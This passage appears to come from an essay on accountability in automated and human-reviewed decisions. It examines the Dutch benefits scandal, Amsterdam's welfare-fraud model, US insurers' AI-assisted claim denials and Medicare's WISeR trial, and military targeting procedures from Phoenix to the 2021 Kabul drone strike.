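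Ministers gave parliament wrong information about this. In December 2021 the government wrote that CAF's investigations had not used the model, but in April 2022 it admitted that the scores could have reached those investigations. In another letter, published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the government conceded that it should have mentioned a second model built with a similar technique. These errors came to light only after the main scandal, so they don't explain why it lasted, but they suggest that ministers had been answering for a system they couldn't accurately describe.

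Parliament had passed the benefit laws, failed to fix them and pressed for tougher action on fraud. The administrative courts upheld a strict reading of them for years. According to the Tweede Kamer's inquiry, the judges knew of the harrowing cases that resulted and ignored them. Dutch officials could point to judgments in their favour, whereas in Robodebt the agency kept using its method after a tribunal ruled against it.

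Few applicants formally challenged the decisions that followed the model's selections. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of these cases. Applicants filed 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. Yet in a sample of childcare files, 46 of the 67 applicants who objected or asked for a revision succeeded.

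In 2020, a first parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), established what had happened, and the government resigned in 2021. The 2024 inquiry asked why it had happened. It concluded that cabinet and parliament had failed, the agency had acted unlawfully and the courts had not protected people, and it warned that the same thing could happen again tomorrow. It was less concerned with individual blame, though it wrote in its foreword that the events were not a natural phenomenon and resulted from individuals' choices. Thompson would have wanted to know which individuals. A cabinet's resignation is a real penalty, but it doesn't identify who should have done what.

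The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021, more than four years after the tip that prompted its investigation. It found three unlawful uses of nationality data and called two of them discriminatory: the indicator in the model and the use of nationality to detect organised fraud. The fine came out of public money, so no official paid it personally.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused. A separate body has been compensating victims, including people officials harmed after the model selected them. In December 2024 the government still hadn't decided whether to compensate people for the use of the model itself.

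### How much harm the model added

Toeslagen tried to measure whether officials treated cases selected by the model more harshly than others, and two outside professors checked the work. For the study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), staff read 600 childcare files selected by the model and 600 selected by an older rule. That rule, "high benefit, high risk", selected large claims. The parliamentary inquiry puts its threshold at €20,000 a year.

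| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected by the high-benefit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised victims of the scandal | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |
| Sent a reminder after an incomplete reply or none | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Marked for manual review of every later change | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |

The first row leaves out 100 files from each group that staff had chosen because the parents were known victims. The second row covers officials' legal duty to send a reminder and wait for its deadline before stopping a benefit. They mostly neglected this duty in both groups, and more often with the simple rule. The results are worse for the model only in the third row, where an official decided whether to add the mark.

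Staff drew equal numbers of files from each outcome, such as stopped, reduced and unchanged, so these figures are not rates for everyone selected. The high-benefit rule is also a poor stand-in for fair selection. Toeslagen had borrowed it from the supervision of value-added tax, and among parents it selected those on low incomes. Still, the comparison shows that once a family came under review, it mattered little whether a learned model or a one-line rule had selected it.

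The model could still have increased the number of victims. It selected about 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were recognised victims. That is roughly one in six of all recognised victims, if the total is 35,000. Some of them would have been reviewed anyway, since Toeslagen had other ways to find cases for its reviewers. But the shared scores may also have contributed to investigations of parents the model never selected. Most of the financial ruin would probably have happened without the model, because the rules turned small errors into huge debts and officials applied those rules by hand.

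Discrimination was a separate harm. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that it was central to the system's design. A 2019 overview supports the charge of unequal selection. In the highest-scoring group, 21 percent lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 percent of other applicants, and 87 percent were single, compared with 14 percent. The ministry attributed part of these differences to demography, since poorer families get larger benefits, but conceded that it couldn't rule out bias. The benefit doesn't require Dutch nationality, so a parent whom the model selected partly for lacking it was wronged even if the review found nothing.

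### Amsterdam tries a model before relying on it

Toeslagen still can't check every application by hand, and it has developed newer selection models. In May 2025 the junior minister, Palmen-Schlangen (2025), told parliament about one of them before its final introduction, as her predecessor had promised. By then the city of Amsterdam had made a more ambitious attempt to show that a welfare model was fair before adopting it.

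When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a learned system to take over the first screening. It used a model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. The designers kept 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

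The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public register of government algorithms, lists further safeguards. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide. Staff received training against automation bias. The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, and the designers dropped some variables because of its objections. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

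Amsterdam first ran the model on past applications and had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality, which work out as follows per 1,000 people in each group.

| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
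|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 40% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 44% | 26% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the measures in the second and fourth rows, and to Dutch applicants by the measure in the third. If the groups really differ in how often an application merits investigation, narrowing one of these gaps will widen another. The city's decision to equalise the second row was a policy choice, like setting a cut-off. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

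The designers then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to those from non-Western nationals and more to those from Western nationals. They did the reverse for the other applications. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost vanished. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap widened.

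### Why the city stopped

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators but sent more, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

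The extra investigations probably happened because the model's cut-off was too low. More than half the cases in its training data had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance because there were so few applications. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. A better trial would have run both side by side.

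Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test the model for about another year, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. He could explain the decision, had the power to make it and expected criticism if he got it wrong. No one met all three conditions for the national model while it was running. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

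The evidence here strongly supports testing before use, provided that the test includes live applications. The corrected model had passed on old data, and its problems appeared only when new people applied. The trial also took the burden of proof off applicants, so the city didn't have to wait for them to show that the system had wronged them.

But when a city stops using a system, another process takes its place. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. According to the Pulitzer Center, nobody systematically tried to correct that bias, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

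## Denying medical treatment by guideline and by algorithm

American health insurers, like Dutch benefit officials, usually have a person make the final decision. A nurse or a program may sort the requests, but a physician makes or signs the refusals. Insurers developed this arrangement decades ago for utilization review, in which their staff compare a treatment request with written criteria of medical necessity and decide whether to pay. A California court examined the arrangement in 1986, in the case of a woman who had lost her leg.

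### Four days instead of eight

Early reviewers read a patient's chart after treatment, so a mistake left someone with an unpaid bill. Medi-Cal, California's programme for people on low incomes, required approval before treatment. Rowen (1986) pointed out in *Wickline v. State of California* that wrongly refusing approval at this stage withholds care and can disable or kill the patient.

In January 1977 surgeons operated three times on Lois Wickline, who had a blocked artery. Her vascular surgeon, Dr Polonsky, then wanted to keep her in hospital for eight more days in case of clots or infection. Medi-Cal's nurse could approve the request but could not refuse or shorten it, so she telephoned whichever programme doctor was free. Dr Glassman, a general surgeon, approved four days without seeing the form. Nobody filled in the space for his reasons, and he later could not recall them. He testified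 that because the form didn't mention Wickline's temperature, diet or bowels, he had assumed they were normal. Her lawyers argued that these had little to do with her circulation.

Wickline's three doctors knew they could call Medi-Cal and ask for more time, but none of them did. Polonsky believed that Medi-Cal had the power to tell him when a patient must leave. Wickline went home on 21 January, and over the following days her leg turned grey and then blue. She returned to hospital after nine days, and Polonsky had to amputate. He testified that the full eight days would have saved the leg.

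A jury found for Wickline, but the appeal court reversed the judgment. It held that the decision to discharge a patient belongs to her own doctor, and that a doctor who "complies without protest" with a payer's limit remains responsible for her care. The court said a payer could also be liable if its procedure was defective, for example if it arbitrarily ignored appeals. But nobody had appealed in this case, so Medi-Cal had not overridden anyone.

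The ruling gave doctors a strong reason to object, but it left nobody liable for the loss of Wickline's leg. Every medical witness agreed that Polonsky had met the professional standard when he discharged her, so on that evidence he wasn't negligent either. Glassman had the power to grant eight days, but he gave no reasons and bore no consequences. His supervisor testified that Medi-Cal's doctors were too busy to telephone treating doctors. The procedure therefore relied on treating doctors to object, but did little to encourage them.

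### A physician outside the insurer

Wickline's doctors would have had to appeal to Medi-Cal's own staff. Over the next 25 years most states gave patients a right to external review, in which a physician independent of the insurer examines a denial and can usually overrule it. California has offered this since 2001 as independent medical review. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended the right to most private health plans.

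Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, has its own appeal system. Many of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract to the government. Patients who are refused a request appeal first to the insurer, which must send the case to an outside reviewer if it upholds the denial. Patients whose plan is ending coverage of their stay in a nursing facility can appeal directly to an outside body, but they usually have only a day or two to do so.

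In principle this is a better safeguard than the one Wickline had, because someone with no stake in the cost can change the result. But an insurer that loses an appeal pays little more than the cost of the treatment it should have covered anyway, so reversals give it only a weak reason to stop making similar denials.

### What happens to a thousand denials

The best-known figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, relays a research group's numbers for 2023. Insurers ruled on nearly 50 million requests for advance approval and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry, but a 2018 report by the health department's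 inspector general, cited in Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, gave a similar success rate of 75 percent.

Because the first appeal goes to the insurer, these figures mostly show insurers reversing themselves and are only indirect evidence about outside physicians. They also leave out most denials. Of every 1,000, about 120 are appealed, and 96 of those appeals succeed. The 880 that aren't appealed stand without review. How well the safeguard works depends on how many of those 880 were wrong, which the appeal figures don't measure. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that each successful appeal corrected a wrong denial and that the 24 failed appeals were against correct ones.

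| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials never appealed | All wrong denials | Share corrected on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 704 | 800 | 12% |
| 40% | 352 | 448 | 21% |
| 10% | 88 | 184 | 52% |

So appeals correct most wrong denials only if fewer than about 11 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong. The top row is probably too pessimistic, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also happen because a doctor supplied a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the original file. But we can't tell from the success rate alone which row is closest to the truth. To find out, an insurer or regulator would have to have outside physicians review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

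An appeal can also succeed too late. If a patient has already left the nursing facility or paid for the bed herself, a reversal may get her the money back but not the weeks of therapy she missed.

### One denial a second

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system compares the treatment code on a claim with the diagnosis and flags combinations that the insurer's rules don't cover. A lawsuit in California alleges that Cigna's doctors then denied these claims in batches, at a rate Potter gives as about one a second. At that speed, a doctor could not have opened any patient's file.

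Cigna disputes this account. It has described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment and doesn't use AI. It also says that the review happens after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care.

The reply relies on the Wickline court's distinction between the two kinds of review, and its point about the severity of the harm is fair. But a patient may still have to pay the bill, and may avoid the same test next time. The reply also doesn't address the main complaint, that a doctor's signature implied a medical judgement no doctor had made. If PxDx only applies fixed rules to codes, Cigna could have told patients that a rule had rejected their claim, and what the rule was.

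No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. A *Minute Order* (2026) from Judge Dale Drozd's court gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask permission to sue on behalf of a class of patients, and gave Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request.

### Predicting the length of a stay

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict earlier, while the patient is still receiving care. The patients are Medicare Advantage members who go to a nursing facility after a hospital stay. The tool compares a new patient with similar past patients, from a database that Potter says covers about six million people. It estimates how long she will stay, how much therapy she will get and where she is likely to go afterwards.

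UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use the estimate. A care coordinator, who may be a nurse or a physical therapist, uses it to help set the dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies. On each date the coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a physician, called a medical director. Coordinators can't deny coverage, and neither could Medi-Cal's nurse in 1977. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

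The plaintiffs allege that the tool replaced the doctors. Their lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also describes internal documents, first reported by the news outlet STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline.

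UnitedHealth denies that naviHealth uses nH Predict to refuse care. It says that only medical directors refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually without relying on the tool. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, admits that Lokken broke his leg and ankle and that someone appealed on his behalf, but denies nearly all of the suit's central claims.

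UnitedHealth could be right that its doctors ignored the tool even if the plaintiffs are right that the tool cut stays short. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average for a coordinator's whole caseload, she could let one patient stay longer only if others left early. Under either version of the target, she would have a reason to refer patients whose stays were running over. Medical directors would then review more patients, and sooner, so they would issue more denials even if they never saw a prediction. Whether this happened depends on how managers used the target, and the parties are still exchanging evidence about that.

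The figures now public don't show whether nH Predict itself increased denials. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth adopted both together, the increase may be due to naviHealth's other practices. Care after a hospital stay also includes care in rehabilitation hospitals, where, according to UnitedHealth, naviHealth doesn't use the tool.

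The "90 percent error rate" often quoted for nH Predict is even weaker evidence. It comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and even if both succeeded, they would not show whether the other 998 denials were wrong.

### A lawsuit about who decides

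In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. If the plaintiffs win, the court will have found that UnitedHealth broke this promise, without ruling on whether Lokken needed more care.

The March 2026 order gives the plaintiffs much of what they would need to trace responsibility inside the company. UnitedHealth must hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how much UnitedHealth expected to save through naviHealth. It must also disclose how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators, and how an internal AI review board oversaw the tool. The order doesn't cover the source code, the underlying data or the medical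 guidelines. These exclusions may not matter much, because the plaintiffs could learn from the code how the tool arrived at 19 days, but not what happened to a coordinator who allowed 25 days.

The court explicitly left open whether naviHealth used the tool to decide coverage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota has since postponed one deadline and asked both sides to propose extending others. By the time of a trial, Lokken's family will have waited more than four years since filing. The insurer Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool.

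### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California made this kind of promise a legal duty. Since January 2025, its law SB 1120 has barred health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another professional competent in the clinical question, must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances and her doctor's recommendation. A plan's AI tools can't base their results solely on data about groups of other patients. According to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, Washington also requires a licensed practitioner to make denials, and Texas, Arizona and Maryland have similar laws.

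Medi-Cal's 1977 procedure would have satisfied a rule requiring only that a clinician decide, since a qualified surgeon, Glassman, cut Wickline's eight days to four. California also requires the clinician to consider the individual patient, which is the more valuable condition. Glassman might have failed it, and a doctor signing one denial a second certainly would. But a regulator can enforce it only by learning how long reviewers spend on a file and what they open, which a signature doesn't record. A plan could log both at little expense. No published before-and-after figures show whether these laws have reduced wrongful denials, and general evidence on nominal human review gives reason to doubt that they have.

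State laws of this kind also have limited reach, because federal law governs Medicare. Artificer Health notes that a company could therefore review patients in Washington under one set of rules for its commercial plans and another for a federal trial.

### Medicare pays contractors from the savings

That trial is WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, had rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, introduced it in six states for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It later delayed two of the services. Private contractors review the requests and may use AI. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or waste, or of low value. It estimates that waste makes up about a quarter of all health spending.

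Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the contractors' pay as a share of the spending they avert. The two main safeguards are that a clinician is supposed to review each denial before it goes out, and that the contractor earns nothing from a denial that a patient gets reversed. The appeal figures above suggest the second safeguard may be weak. If WISeR patients appealed as rarely as Medicare Advantage members and won as often, a contractor would keep its payment on about 904 of every 1,000 denials. CMS also cuts the pay of contractors with low quality scores, but only by 5 to 10 percent, according to documents published by EFF, a digital rights group.

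Early results vary widely. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) relays a report that the Texas contractor approved 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent once physicians had reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not passed the first screening. This is evidence against the idea that they merely sign what the system gives them, though the figures cover a short period in one state. Medicare Advantage plans, by comparison, often approve over 90 percent of requests. In Washington the contractor, Virtix, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other contractor together issued more than 20,000 denials in that time.

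Those rates don't show how many denials were wrong, and later rates will be harder to interpret. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) announced that providers with approval rates of 80 percent or more would be exempt starting in June. Their requests will drop out of the statistics, so the approval rate may fall even if reviewers don't become stricter.

The clearest failures were in notifying people. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages that EFF obtained by suing the government. Contractors were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to New Jersey's contractor that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, and to Arizona's that it had apparently sent no decision letters at all. Virtix had sent some blank or incomplete letters. Without a letter,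 a patient doesn't know what to appeal, and under this payment scheme appeals are what cost the contractor money. New Jersey's contractor took full responsibility for its backlog, while Arizona's blamed a late start and technical problems that it said had not affected clinical review.

Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, instead told CMS a month before launch that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request until the software was finished. CMS could require approval whenever any contractor misses the deadline, just as an unanswered credit dispute is resolved in the consumer's favour. Some wasteful treatment would be approved, but the burden of delay would fall on the contractor, which can prevent it.

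Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous". In an April survey, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Providers in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These are complaints and estimates from people who dislike the programme, and Hanson cautions that the CMS letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. KFF, in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, expected only a modest effect in the first year, because relatively few patients use these services and most of the spending is on skin substitutes.

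CMS supervised its contractors more actively than the data integrity boards had supervised computer matching. Within three months it had challenged four of the six contractors, and it threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But GAO concluded in May 2026 that the launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that this finding let Democrats force a vote on repeal, which the Senate defeated in July along party lines. However, a Republican-led House committee had backed a ban on funding the programme, and the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December. Thirty-one House Democrats have complained that CMS has not released comprehensive data, and have asked for its denial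 rates, appeals and reversals.

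## Lists of people to kill

An insurer that refuses treatment must at least send the patient a letter, and she can appeal. A person on a military kill list gets no notice, and after a strike it is too late to appeal. The only safeguards are the approval before the strike and the investigation after it. Governments have therefore built long approval procedures in which many offices look at each name. But each office can assume that another has done the real checking.

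### Quotas in the Phoenix Program

In 1968 South Vietnam set up the Phoenix Program, with American money and advisers, to coordinate its police, militias and army against the "Viet Cong infrastructure". That term meant the civilian side of the communist insurgency, including party officials, tax collectors and propagandists. The program's rules excluded ordinary guerrillas and villagers who merely paid communist taxes.

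The CIA's *Everything Senators Might Want to Know About Phoenix* (1973), a briefing for an official facing confirmation hearings, describes a procedure that was careful on paper. The rules required reports on a suspect from three agencies before an official signed an arrest order. After the arrest, the authorities had about six weeks to investigate. A committee then released the suspect, detained him for up to two years or sent him to a military court. But an official could also issue a warrant after an arrest.

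The government also set quotas for how many people each area should "neutralise", meaning capture, kill or persuade to defect. The national goal was 12,000 people in 1968 and 1,800 a month in 1969. The CIA's *Comments on the 6 October 1969 Paper Entitled 'The Phoenix Program'* (1969) defended these numbers as no more arbitrary than the targets of other programmes, and argued that goals based only on existing capabilities would provide "little stimulus to progress". It admitted a "very real danger" that someone could use Phoenix's information to eliminate political opponents, but said that any safeguard depended on Washington's influence over Saigon.

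The quotas rewarded officials for reporting more and better results. *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (Strick van Linschoten, 2011) quotes a book by the historian Mark Moyar, who writes that the South Vietnamese often reported dead people as high-ranking communists, including some who had not been communists at all. A separate scheme paid people for persuading communists to defect. The Americans estimated that, in some places, up to half of those who came in through it had never belonged to the Viet Cong.

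The CIA's yearly totals show that the programme's results changed greatly.

| Year | Captured | Defected | Killed | Killed, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 11,288 | 2,229 | 2,259 | 14% |
| 1969 | 8,515 | 4,832 | 6,187 | 32% |
| 1970 | 6,405 | 7,745 | 8,191 | 37% |
| 1971 | 5,012 | 5,621 | 7,057 | 40% |
| 1972 | 2,138 | 1,586 | 2,675 | 42% |

From 1970, a prisoner counted towards the total only if he received at least a year's sentence or detention. This presumably stopped officials from claiming credit for people they soon released, but it also made a capture less likely to count than a killing. The new rule can't explain most of the rise, because the share killed had already doubled in 1969. The CIA maintained that most of the dead were killed in combat and that it preferred captures because prisoners could be questioned, but an officer who was short of his quota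 had a reason to prefer killings.

### A list written mostly afterwards

*Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence* (Douglass, 2015) analysed the programme's surviving database, which covers 73,712 suspects from July 1970 to December 1972. Clerks had entered 65 percent of them only after their death, capture or defection. To Van Xiem, for example, was on no blacklist. He defected on 21 March 1971, and his record went into the national database four days later. Most of the other entries were for wanted people still at large, and the database shows only about 7 percent of these as later neutralised.

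The database was therefore used more often to record results than to select targets. More than half of the people killed or captured had been on a local blacklist, so the operations weren't random. But by Douglass's figures, about two in three of those killed died in operations that had no specific target. A clerk could report someone killed in a sweep as a Viet Cong official, with no committee to question the report.

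A technical error later made the evidence look even worse than it was. In 2007, two scholars using the database found that suspects with confirmed evidence against them were much less likely to be killed or captured than suspects without it. Douglass traced this to a file conversion that had turned blanks into "No", so all 48,074 people entered after the fact counted as unconfirmed, although that field had never applied to them. The data can't show whether strong evidence affected who was killed or captured.

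Phoenix was mostly a programme of arrests and defections. RAND's *The Phoenix Program and Contemporary Counterinsurgency* (2009) concludes that it helped the war effort but did substantial political harm to the United States. Nobody can say how many of the 26,369 dead were in the wrong category. Villard (2021), a US Army historian, writes that there is no way to prove they were all Viet Cong agents and that some certainly were not.

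### From target folder to baseball card

In Afghanistan, NATO forces kept a Joint Prioritized Effects List of people to kill, capture or watch. According to leaked documents described in Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2014), it held up to 750 names at a time, and locating a mobile phone was sometimes enough to start an operation. A phone's signal can show where it is but not who is holding it. Vice News reports that the list expanded to include drug traffickers after NATO defence ministers decided in October 2008 to treat those with ties to the Taliban as legitimate targets.

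For suspects elsewhere, the Obama administration developed a database called the disposition matrix. UPI's *U.S. redesigns terrorist target list* (2012) describes it as listing suspects' names alongside the resources available to track them down. The law professor Gregory McNeal reconstructed the approval procedure from press reports and other sources in Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail* and related articles.

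An analyst opens a target folder containing informants' reports, intercepted calls, pictures and a diagram of the suspect's contacts. Staff who did not collect this information review it. Other agencies then comment on whether the identification is sound, how many bystanders might die and whether a strike would be legal. A further check covers whether the killing would serve national policy. Senior officials vote to agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain. By this stage they usually see a "baseball card", one slide with a photograph, the person's rank and a summary of the evidence. In Lawfare's *The Politics of Accountability for Targeted Killings*, McNeal describes how the name then goes up through the National Counterterrorism Center and a meeting of deputies to the president.

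Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations name the wrong person, and that each review catches half of the mistakes that reach it. Three independent reviews would leave about 12 mistakes. But if the second and third reviewers read only a summary prepared from the first review, and the summary leaves out whatever was doubtful, 50 mistakes would remain, even though the file would show the same three approvals.

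McNeal generally favours the procedure, with good reason. The folder records who approved what, so an investigator could trace a mistake to a person, which was not possible with Phoenix's sweeps. But he concedes that the officials who see the card rely on the earlier checks, and that with dozens of people involved, each can claim to have relied on somebody else's analysis. The last people to approve a name may also know little about it. One CIA official who gave legal approval for killings told an interviewer quoted by PBS that the names on the list all sounded alike to him. He also worried that people would second-guess him "if the wrong person got hit".

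Congress could in theory check all this, but members of the intelligence committees can't share what they learn with most of their colleagues, and other committees control the money. McNeal also doubts members of Congress have much reason to try. A politician who argued for sparing a suspect could lose her seat if he later carried out an attack, whereas few voters would punish her for a wrongful killing abroad. In Albright's model, a bail judge faces a similar imbalance, because the public sees only one of her two possible mistakes.

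### Killing people without knowing their names

Some strikes targeted people whose names were unknown. From about 2008, the CIA attacked groups of men in Pakistan whose behaviour fitted a pattern, such as carrying weapons or visiting a suspected training camp. Officials called these "signature strikes". Someone had to set the cut-off for how much suspicious behaviour was enough. In a region where many civilians carry guns, a loose pattern would fit many people who had nothing to do with al-Qaeda.

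The way officials classified the dead could then hide mistakes. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The government denied in 2016 that it counted all such men near a target as combatants. Military documents that The Intercept published in 2015 described a similar practice during a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, in which people killed alongside a target were recorded as enemies killed in action. Over one five-month period of the campaign, nearly nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets.

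If an agency assumes that an unidentified man it killed was an enemy, its strikes will appear accurate however it chooses targets, and it will learn little about which patterns to stop using. Phoenix had the same defect, although its officials had to invent a rank for the dead man.

### Near certainty

In May 2013 President Obama signed guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, which covered Yemen and Somalia but not Afghanistan. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Capture had to be infeasible, and the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Senior officials from several departments reviewed each nomination, and if they disagreed, the president decided.

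The guidance's effect on civilian deaths is hard to measure. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 non-combatants. Outside groups' estimates ranged from about 200 to more than 900. The official figures weren't broken down by year, so they can't be used to compare deaths before and after the guidance. Independent counts for Pakistan show that civilian deaths fell steeply after 2010, well before the guidance. It may have preserved an improvement already under way, and the drop in the number of strikes also reduced deaths.

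Near certainty also describes what officials believe, and they can be nearly certain and wrong. In December 2013, seven months after the guidance, an American drone hit a wedding procession in Yemen. Human Rights Watch concluded that some or all of the 12 dead may have been civilians, while American officials said they were militants. In January 2015 a strike near the Afghan–Pakistani border killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, after long surveillance had shown no sign of them. The standard makes officials wait and watch for longer, which must prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't help when what they observe is misleading.

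The rules also changed with each president. In 2017 President Trump dropped the requirement of an imminent threat and let commanders approve more strikes themselves. President Biden brought back White House approval, first as a temporary measure in 2021 and then as formal policy in 2022. Trump loosened the limits again in early 2025. Because these rules were executive policy, presidents could change them without Congress, and the families of the dead could not enforce them in court.

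### What the Kabul inquiry found

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours. The strike team interpreted the driver's stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers held water. The team fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

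The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the attack a "righteous strike". The military admitted its mistake after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements. Commanders had treated the attack as self-defence, which required only reasonable certainty, so the stricter standard of the 2013 guidance would not have applied.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. He blamed breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, meaning the team took ambiguous evidence as support for what it already believed. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, although he thought this was easy to miss at the time. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to challenge the prevailing interpretation. But he found no violation of the law, and in December 2021 the defense secretary accepted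 his commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone.

This argument has some merit. After the 1991 runway collision in Los Angeles, investigators learned more because the controller had no reason to hide her mistake. Said's findings were also specific enough to act on. But an institution that spares individuals so that it can learn then has to make the changes.

The Pentagon did make changes for a time after the Kabul strike. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes an August 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, for which the Pentagon hired about 166 people. A study of more than 2,000 incidents provided good evidence for the plan. It had found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. According to Crootof, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since scrapped the policies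 and eliminated the positions. Those changes might have justified the fact that nobody bore consequences for the strike.

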